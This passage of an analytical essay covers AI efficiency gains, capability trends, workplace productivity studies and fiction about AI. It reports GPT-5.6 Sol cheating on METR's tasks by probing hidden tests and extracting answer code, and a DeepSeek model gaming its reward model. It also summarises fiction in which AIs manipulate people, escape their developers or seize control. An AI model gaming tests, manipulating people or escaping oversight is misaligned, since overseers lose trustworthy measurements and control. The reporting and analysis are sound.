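*e* = *W* × *h*

where *W* is a table that converts the model's output format into its input format. The researchers could calculate *W* from the model's existing parameters, so the basic version needed no training. The model switched to writing when its probabilities were spread widely enough over different tokens, or when the likeliest next token was one that marks the end of a text.

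With this method, Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, improved from 70.0% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of one problem out of 30. It used 32% fewer tokens (10,661 instead of 15,730), even counting each latent step as a token. A version trained to use latent steps reached 80.0% with 33% fewer tokens, though some of that improvement may have come from the training data, which the researchers prepared with a stronger model's help.

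Qwen3-14B was also the most favourable case. Li and colleagues tried the untrained method on three models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and seven tests. It saved tokens in 19 of the 21 model-test pairs. Accuracy rose in nine pairs, fell in nine and stayed the same in three, with an average change of −0.3 points. The method therefore saves computation fairly reliably but doesn't make models better at reasoning.

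When the researchers fixed the number of latent steps in advance, Qwen3-14B never scored above 63.3% on the AIME, and its score fell when it stayed latent too long before returning to writing. They think models need written steps for exact calculation and checking. This gives some support to Patel's suggestion that AI systems might choose to keep using discrete symbols.

*Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.5% higher accuracy and 27.2% shorter reasoning than other latent methods, so these figures don't measure the benefit of reasoning without words. It is also unclear how latent methods would work in a frontier model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest model in the *LaTER* tests.

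The main drawback is that people can no longer read the reasoning. Li and colleagues translated each latent state into its nearest token, and the early ones often came out as blanks or line breaks. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that latent states in models of up to 8 billion parameters have a similar structure to written reasoning, and that researchers can steer them. That may eventually lead to useful monitoring tools, but a structural similarity is much less informative than a written statement of what the model is about to do.

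### Passing internal states between agents

Agents can also send each other internal states instead of written messages. They usually send a "key-value cache", the numbers a model stores about the text it has processed. The LatentMAS paper reported a 2.8% gain over the same agents using text, and credited it to the "latent thoughts" the agents exchanged.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this explanation by sending the receiving agent the cache from a different question. On standard tests, the wrong cache worked about as well as the right one. On a set of medical questions, for instance, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping in another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from getting a normal-looking cache, regardless of which question it came from.

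The channel can carry information when the receiver needs it. In another test, only the sender saw a short list of made-up facts, and the receiver had to answer a four-option question about them. Three of the five models answered all or nearly all the questions correctly, and a fourth did almost as well. One of these four, Qwen3-8B, got only 23% to 25% right when the cache held irrelevant facts. The fifth model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, got about 85% right from the cache but almost 100% when it could read the facts as text. Cheng and colleagues also tested two other systems and found partial transfer in one and none in the other.

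*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes one that compresses caches to between a fifth and a sixth of their size with almost no reported loss of accuracy. But an internal state can take thousands of times as many bits as a word, so even a compressed cache is far larger than a written message. Sending it could still save computation, because the receiver doesn't have to process the sender's text again. However, the agents generally need to run on compatible models, and the exchange leaves no readable transcript.

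### Software interfaces made for machines

Most software is designed for a person who looks at a screen and clicks. An agent can use it the same way, or it can use typed commands or an API, which lets one program call another directly. Results are mixed on whether agents do better with commands and APIs.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave screen agents and command-line agents the same 440 desktop tasks. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of them and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The command-line agents often lacked a command they needed. After the researchers used feedback from the automatic checkers to add missing commands, the command-line success rate rose to 69.3%. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), the same model worked through a screen and through an API in four competitions. Its two scores were within four points of each other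 in each competition, and the screen score was higher in two.

Commands have a large advantage on some tasks. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), command-line agents did much better than screen agents on phone tasks and took about half as many steps, but the researchers had chosen tasks that suited commands, such as adding up figures across many records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off between the precise meaning of API calls and the wider reach of screens, which work even with old software that has no API. An agent can also use both, which the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes as much more efficient than using either alone.

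In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) tried to build a better interface for agents. Their system, ANIS, runs an application, tries out its operations and keeps those whose effects are still there after it saves and reopens the file. It then turns these into short commands with clear descriptions. They compared ANIS with the interface that each application provides for human programmers, using the same model, tasks and checkers.

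With the programmers' interface, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 68.5% of 368 tasks and used an average of 84,400 tokens per task. With ANIS, it completed 72.3% and used an average of 22,600. Combining common sequences into single commands raised success to 74.5% and cut the average to 21,200 tokens, a quarter of what the programmers' interface required. But ANIS took between 17 and 36 hours to build each application's commands. It also did worse on two of the eight applications, including the design program FreeCAD, where success fell from 96.8% to 77.4%, partly because some necessary commands were missing.

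Two of their other results count against the idea that human-oriented design mainly hinders machines. First, agents did better with newer releases of the same software, which developers had improved for people. On the mapping program QGIS, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 41% with the oldest release to 69% with the newest. Second, telling agents not to use the commands that let them inspect their own work reduced their success rate from 72.3% to 60.3%. Checking uses tokens, but it raised the success rate by more than three times as much as the basic switch to machine-oriented commands did.

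*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that when people and agents share software, the interface has to remain understandable so that people can supervise the agents and step in.

### Breaking the rules of a task

An AI can also save effort by ignoring rules, which can badly distort measurements of its ability. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A well-known trend in AI progress is based on this measure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

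METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

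| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates come from the same attempts. An example with invented numbers shows how they can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below, equal to or above 16 hours, depending on how cheating is scored.

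Counting cheating as success makes a shortcut look like much harder work. Suppose an engineer would need 20 hours to write a program that predicts delivery times, and a checker compares the program's output with a stored list. A model that finds the list and copies it could pass in five minutes. The model would get credit for 20 hours of engineering, but its program would be useless for tomorrow's deliveries. Finding the list takes skill, and a security team should worry about it, but the test was meant to measure a different skill.

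Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

METR could also read the model's written reasoning, and noticed that the model reasoned about the test environment. If the model had reasoned in latent states, testers would have had less evidence about whether it was trying to solve a task or get around it.

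### How large the gains are

These experiments measure different things, so their results don't fit on one scale. The closest comparison available for each constraint gives a rough idea of size:

| Constraint dropped | Closest comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master | 89 wins in 100 games |
| Readable worked solutions | R1-Zero against an early version of R1 | 4 points on the AIME, but a loss of 25 points on following instructions |
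| Written reasoning | Qwen3-14B with and without untrained latent steps | 16% to 32% fewer tokens |
| Written messages | The right cache against a mismatched one | little or none on standard tests |
| Programmers' interface | ANIS against each application's own interface | 6 points, with 75% fewer tokens |
| Rules of the task | The same attempts under two scoring rules | an apparent time horizon more than 20 times as long |

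The largest resource saving in the table is the fourfold reduction in tokens with ANIS. That is a big saving for anyone who pays by the token, but it is far smaller than the factors of thousands in some theoretical arguments. The result for the AI persuader fits this pattern. It lost its lead over expert debaters when researchers limited its speed and length, but being free to write more had gained it only about 4 points.

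Every row also depends on an automatic check, such as the rules of Go, an answer key or a script that inspects a saved file. No program can reliably check whether an essay is good, so DeepSeek trained a reward model to score general answers by what people would prefer. In one run, the reward model's scores kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming contests, because it had learned to produce whatever the reward model scored highly. DeepSeek therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people at any task that a program can check, but says that reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable check is still an open problem.

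GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on METR's tasks by passing the automatic checks without doing the work, which suggests that even the first half of that prediction needs a qualification. A developer who used checks like these for training, and didn't notice the exploits, would reward the model for finding more of them.

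## Measured trends and workplace evidence on rapid gains

Dropping a single human constraint has rarely made an AI system more than a few times more efficient. But developers improve their systems in many ways at once, and moderate gains multiply over the years. Several organisations track the combined result by testing what the best models can do or estimating how much computation they need. Studies of companies that use AI show how much of the improvement reaches finished products.

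### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing human experts on a set of tasks and then giving the model the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time at tasks that took people about 110 minutes. A model may finish such a task in five minutes, so the 110 minutes doesn't measure how long o3 worked.

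The horizons of the best models have grown exponentially, but METR has published several doubling times:

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024, original tasks, tentative | about 4 months | 8 times |
| Since 2024, original tasks, later estimate | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

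The last two rows cover the same period. METR (2026) revised its tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, which raised the implied growth from 10 times a year to 17 times. A further correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The best models are also now too capable for the test to measure reliably. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

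All of METR's tasks involve software or research, and they are tidier than most real work, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a model can do half of all two-day jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other domains, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, but much of that data was less reliable.

### The capabilities index

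Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates both the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model, so it can compare models that took different tests. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year.

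A point on the index has no obvious meaning, but gains can be compared with the effect of more training computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that implies a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, so a year's progress is almost as large as the gain from one such increase.

### Fast growth without acceleration

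A time horizon that keeps doubling every four months is growing at a constant rate, so steepness alone does not show that either trend is accelerating. Epoch AI looks for acceleration using the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line.

By that test, progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and that METR's horizon began growing 40% faster around October 2024. But the index is very uncertain before 2023, so the earlier pace is hard to estimate.

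A single increase in speed is also different from continuing acceleration. Yearly gains of 8, 15, 15 and 15 points would mean that progress sped up once and then held steady. A strengthening feedback loop would produce gains more like 8, 11, 15 and 21. The straight line since September 2024 looks like the first pattern. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, so one new training method may explain it.

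More computation and ordinary research could account for most of the present pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that better methods have roughly tripled the usefulness of each unit every year. Together, these would multiply effective computation by 12 to 15 a year, which would add 16 to 18 points to the index. This estimate is rough because public data on training computation has been scarce since 2024, but it assumes no extra contribution from AI systems doing AI research.

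### Better algorithms and cheaper tokens

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computation better methods save. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Researchers can now train a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 at its basic task, predicting text, about 700 times faster than in 2019, an average speedup of 2.5 times a year.

Estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different things:

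| What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5 times |
| Pre-training at the scale of frontier models | 2.5 times |
| Pre-training, from a separate study | 3 times |
| The whole process of building a model | 3.5 or 10 times |
| Catching up with a capability that a leading model already has | as much as about 60 times |

Over three years, a gain of 3 times a year multiplies efficiency by 27, and a gain of 10 times a year multiplies it by 1,000. The figure of 60 is a poor guide to how fast the leader can improve, because a developer who is catching up can copy the leader's methods or train on its output.

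The first two rows matter for claims about self-improving AI. If the best new methods help mainly at large scale, as Cunningham and colleagues discuss, an AI that discovers them can't benefit until someone supplies enough chips to use them.

Customers see efficiency as a price, usually per million tokens, but the price of a finished task can move quite differently. If *p* is the price per token, *t* the number of tokens per attempt, *h* the cost of having a person check each attempt and *q* the share of attempts that succeed, then:

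cost per finished task = (*p* × *t* + *h*) / *q*

Suppose a chatbot costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time, and that checking each attempt costs $5. Each success costs an average of $10.40. A later agent costs $1 per million tokens and succeeds 80% of the time, but it uses 2 million tokens. If checking still costs $5, each success now costs an average of $8.75. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the AI bill for each attempt has risen tenfold, and each success is only 16% cheaper.

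He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in actual spending at a software company they studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Output rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, so spending per unit of output increased more than tenfold. Some of that increase reflects more developers adopting the tool, and some of the work may have been harder.

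### What AI developers report about themselves

AI companies have the best view of whether AI is speeding up AI research, and also an interest in saying that it is. The figures they publish measure very different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 26% | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision (August 2026; under 1% in February) |
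| About 3 to 52 times | How much faster successive Claude models made a piece of AI training code run |
| About 4 times | Productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported from using Claude |
| About 8 times | Growth in lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| 64% | How often Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers (50% for Claude models from 2025) |
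| 100-fold | Growth in six months in the share of OpenAI's research computation that runs AI for internal coding |

None of these measures the speed of research as a whole. If tasks that take up 26% of research time became instant, research would be only 35% faster, by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be smaller, because Claude takes time to do the work and people take time to supervise it. Anthropic also used its own models to decide which work Claude led.

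The speed-up of training code is the old running time divided by the new one, so it depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Engineers have already optimised the code that trains frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency. No AI can make that code more than twice as fast.

The 100-fold rise in OpenAI's figure shows that the company finds it worthwhile to use AI for coding, but the figure measures an input rather than output. Lines of code aren't a much better measure of output, since a model can easily write ten lines where two would do.

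However, Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Such a doubling would mean that AI's help, rather than more chips or staff, was producing two years' worth of progress every year. Anthropic could therefore have AI writing much more of its code without its models improving twice as fast.

### Twice as many changes at one company

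In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company studied by He and colleagues told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version.

The company came close to an ideal setting, with no limits on developers' AI use and many recently created projects. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers over 28 months. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

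That before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Output jumped by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain built up with use.

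Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted it gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because conditions at the company were so favourable. In code from before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance.

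The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers probably didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review covered 84%, up from about 19%.

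It isn't clear whether this did any harm. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure would miss code that works now but would be hard to maintain in three years.

Other developers report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 77.8% said more pull requests have needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. People unhappy about reviewing AI-written code may have been more likely to answer, so the percentage may not hold for developers in general.

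### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some individual projects have gone much faster than any of these averages. The best-known example is Bun, Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript programs. AI made it possible to port Bun to another programming language in 11 days. The port came to 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day.

Porting software suits AI unusually well. Unlike a new product, a port has an existing program that defines what it should do, and a computer can run the same tests on both versions. As a single success, this port shows what is possible under good conditions, but not how often similar attempts fail or how much a typical company would gain.

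It also shows why human review becomes a bottleneck. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need more than 1,000 hours to read that much code, or about half a year of full-time work. A team that read every line would have lost most of the time AI had saved. The team could rely on tests instead, but only if they covered everything that mattered.

### From more code to more software

The evidence from the Bun port and the company study doesn't cover the final product, software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They first looked at commits, the individual changes that developers save as they work. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with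 autonomous agents.

The gains shrank at each later stage. Developers made 180% more commits but worked on only about 50% more projects and published about 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

They explain this by pointing to weak links, the steps that AI hasn't sped up as much. Before software reaches its users, someone has to choose what to build, review the code and approve the release. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. It would be zero if each were useless without a matching amount of the other, like left and right shoes, and infinite if either would do.

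A standard formula turns the elasticity into a prediction. Let *A* be the amount of work AI helps with and *H* the amount of work that only people do, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 0.25, then:

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, gives an output of 1.24. The assumption that the two kinds of work matter equally is only for illustration, but the predicted gain of 24% is close to the actual 30% rise in releases. With the same assumption, the gain depends heavily on the elasticity:

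| How easily AI work can replace human work | Gain in output from 180% more AI-assisted work |
|---|---|
| Perfectly (infinite elasticity) | 90% |
| Moderately (elasticity of 1) | 67% |
| With difficulty (elasticity of 0.25) | 24% |

In the last case, even unlimited AI-assisted work would raise output by only 26%. If people also completed 50% more of their share of the work, output would be 80% higher. The best investment for a company in this position is whatever relieves its reviewers and managers. MIT Sloan likewise concludes in its account of the research that AI's effect on productivity depends on whether it eases constraints later in the process.

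The number of releases may understate the benefit, since each one could contain more improvements than before. App use may have failed to grow because people have limited time for apps, which faster programming can't increase, so a new app may take users from an old one.

### Engineering without a publishable result

Research has its own weak links, such as choosing a promising idea and recognising when it has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle these steps, using "shadow evaluations". They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and researchers who had spent months on the question could judge its work.

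Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use and a separate budget for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only human help was a software repair, extra time and a request for clearer writing. Before the test, the team had asked twelve of its members for predictions, and nearly all who answered the question about failures expected errors the agents couldn't resolve.

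The research itself was poor. The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but abandoned them after small tests that couldn't settle the question. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five.

More money or criticism wouldn't obviously have helped. Both agents spent less than half their model budget. They also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed.

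Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Developers have since released stronger models. The results are good evidence that those agents could handle the engineering on a research project and still fail at the research, but they don't show how long that will remain true.

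It is also uncertain how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. If a company can improve its models by trying thousands of small changes and keeping those that raise a score, it may not need an agent that can write a good conference paper.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to AI research is large enough to cause a "self-sustaining acceleration". They mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Their condition has three parts:

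returns to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The first part compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set this part at 1. The third part comes from the relationship between computation and the Epoch index, and is about 6.5. The condition holds if the second part is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

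To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI had little effect on productivity at the start and has since quadrupled it, as Anthropic's staff reported. This gives a compound gain of 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

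The fourfold gain is probably too high. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Labour is also only one input to research, so making researchers faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount.

The threshold is uncertain too, since it depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. With research effort still tripling each year, other published estimates give:

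| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Combining the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with the fourfold gain would put AI research just past the threshold, but both figures are generous. If algorithms are now improving tenfold a year, research effort has probably also grown faster than before, which would raise the threshold again. Still, this conclusion changes with one uncertain input, so it can't rule much out. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

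Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month, the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam judged that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "recursive self-improvement." Some people use the term for any technology that helps to improve itself, and AI does this when it writes code for its successors. A self-sustaining acceleration requires much more, and Amodei's statement could be true without one. The rest of the disagreement is about which evidence to trust. A company can see its own projects speed up, but each project may depend on people and chips in ways that limit overall progress. Naam's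 reading concerns work closer to what an intelligence explosion would need, but AI could be improving at the few difficult tasks measured and still score the same because it can't yet complete them.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in areas where a computer can check the result, such as programming and mathematics. An AI could then improve quickly at making algorithms more efficient, but only slowly in the judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked, or in most paid work.

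## Fiction, scenarios and forecasts as sources of expectation

Film-makers and novelists described persuasive and extremely fast machines long before researchers could measure either ability. Forecasters have since added scenarios with specific dates and numerical predictions. The weight each of these deserves depends on what it has to assume and whether anyone could find out that it was wrong.

### Machines that win people over

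In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer called Caleb spends a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan, to judge whether a robot called Ava has a mind. Ava gains his sympathy and warns him, during power cuts she causes, that Nathan is lying to him. Caleb secretly reprograms the doors so she can escape, and she leaves him locked inside.

In *Ex Machina*, Ava persuades Caleb to help her escape, but Nathan has made this easier for her. He chose Caleb for the purpose because Caleb was lonely and had no family, and he based Ava's looks on the pornography Caleb had searched for. Caleb has nobody else to talk to, and Nathan tells him that Ava is using him only after Caleb has reprogrammed the doors. Ava never persuades Nathan to let her out, although he has known her for longer, so even within the story she is far from irresistible.

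In *Ex Machina*, Ava manipulates Caleb even though he knows throughout that she is a machine. This is more plausible than it may seem. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, so far, telling people that AI wrote a message hasn't made the message less persuasive.

Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) is about attachment more than argument. Theodore, a lonely man going through a divorce, falls in love with Samantha, the AI in his new operating system. She later admits that she is talking with 8,316 people at once and is in love with 641 of them. She also talks with another AI "post-verbally", a fictional version of AIs communicating without human-readable language. Nobody in the film uses her influence to promote a product or a candidate, not even the company that sells her. Real researchers, however, got a chatbot to push sponsored books simply by instructing it to.

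### Machines that plan too fast to stop

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts humans in the position of an AI. Humanity lives in a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens, who send it pictures by making stars flicker. Humans work out the physics of the aliens' universe from a few of these pictures. Much later, they take half an hour of alien time to persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They then crack some servers and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of vials, which creates self-assembling machines in the aliens' world.

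The operation lasts three alien days, or half a billion human years, so the humans think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate for chips over neurons implies an advantage of 50,000 times, which is less than a millionth of that. The humans also stay united throughout, the aliens have no monitoring that might catch them, and the vials work the first time. The humans learn the physics of the aliens' world from the aliens' own papers and do the engineering in simulation, without running any experiments in that world.

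Yudkowsky wrote the story to challenge the assumption that humans already learn nearly as much as anyone could from a given amount of data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton by Newton's formula, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. A video of two apples falling side by side therefore seems to count against the idea that masses attract each other. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind to detect the attraction. More frames wouldn't help much, because the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first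 2,000. titotal accepts that an AI given the same experiments could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did, but argues that it couldn't have done so without the experiments.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses. But the plot depends on designing a self-assembling machine. The designer has to know which hypothesis is true, and titotal argues that this takes observations suited to the question. He concedes that a real AI would have far more than three frames to work with, so his objection applies to plans that assume no testing is needed, not to fast science in general.

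Two recent scenarios stay closer to existing technology. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows an imaginary company month by month as its AI systems take over AI research. One model reasons without words (latent reasoning), and hundreds of thousands of copies of its successor run at about 50 times human thinking speed. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which AI kills nearly everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about an AI called Sable, which also uses latent reasoning. Sable escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. The book presents the story as one way things could go, not as a prediction.

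| Work | What the machine achieves | What the plot needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Ex Machina* | One man opens the doors | A target chosen for his loneliness, with nobody else to ask |
| *Her* | A man falls in love | A user who wants company, and a seller who never exploits it |
| *That Alien Message* | Power over another world in three days | An enormous advantage in speed, no monitoring, and designs that work untested |
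| *AI 2027*, darker ending | Control of AI research, then of the world | Research that keeps speeding up while chips stay scarce, and leaders who go ahead despite warnings |
| The story of Sable | Escape, then an engineered disease | An escape nobody notices, no rival AI strong enough to stop it, and biology that works as planned |

Every machine in the table can also reach the people it needs. Hackenburg and colleagues list access among the barriers that might limit persuasive AI in practice, because messaging systems check who is using them and will probably check more strictly as AI improves.

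### Whether fiction changes beliefs

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes for AI, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will give them longer lives, freedom from work, the satisfaction of their desires and power over others. The matching fears are losing their identity, becoming redundant, losing interest in one another and having AI turn on them. Cave and Dihal argue that such ideas can influence how people develop and regulate AI, even when the ideas have little to do with the technology.

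A survey can show what audiences believe, which a catalogue of stories can't. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed a panel of 1,078 people in the UK about the eight ideas. Those who had heard of AI said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and how likely they thought it was.

| AI might... | Had heard this | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
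|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| suit us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
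| make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

People were more concerned than excited about six of the eight ideas, including two that Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes. One of those two was the perfect friend, which is roughly the plot of the film *Her*. But the idea that AI would make life easier was both the most welcome and the one that the largest number of people thought likely.

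The better-known ideas also tended to seem more likely, with a correlation of 0.82 across the eight. This doesn't show that hearing a story makes people believe it, because people may repeat an idea that already seems plausible, and the question covered news and conversation as well as fiction. When 622 people described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, most often the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Cave and colleagues say this is too few to draw conclusions from. A quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots, perhaps partly because of films, though robotics and AI also overlap in reality.

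The survey gives no sign that gloomy stories also make people fatalistic. About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, but their answers were unrelated to which ideas they had heard.

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied. That correlation could arise because people enjoy stories they agree with, but in one experiment, readers given instructions that made absorption harder changed their beliefs less. Calling a story fact or fiction generally made no difference, so a story can change beliefs even when readers know it is fiction. The experiments didn't use stories about AI, so they don't show how much a film like *Ex Machina* affects what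 people expect of AI.

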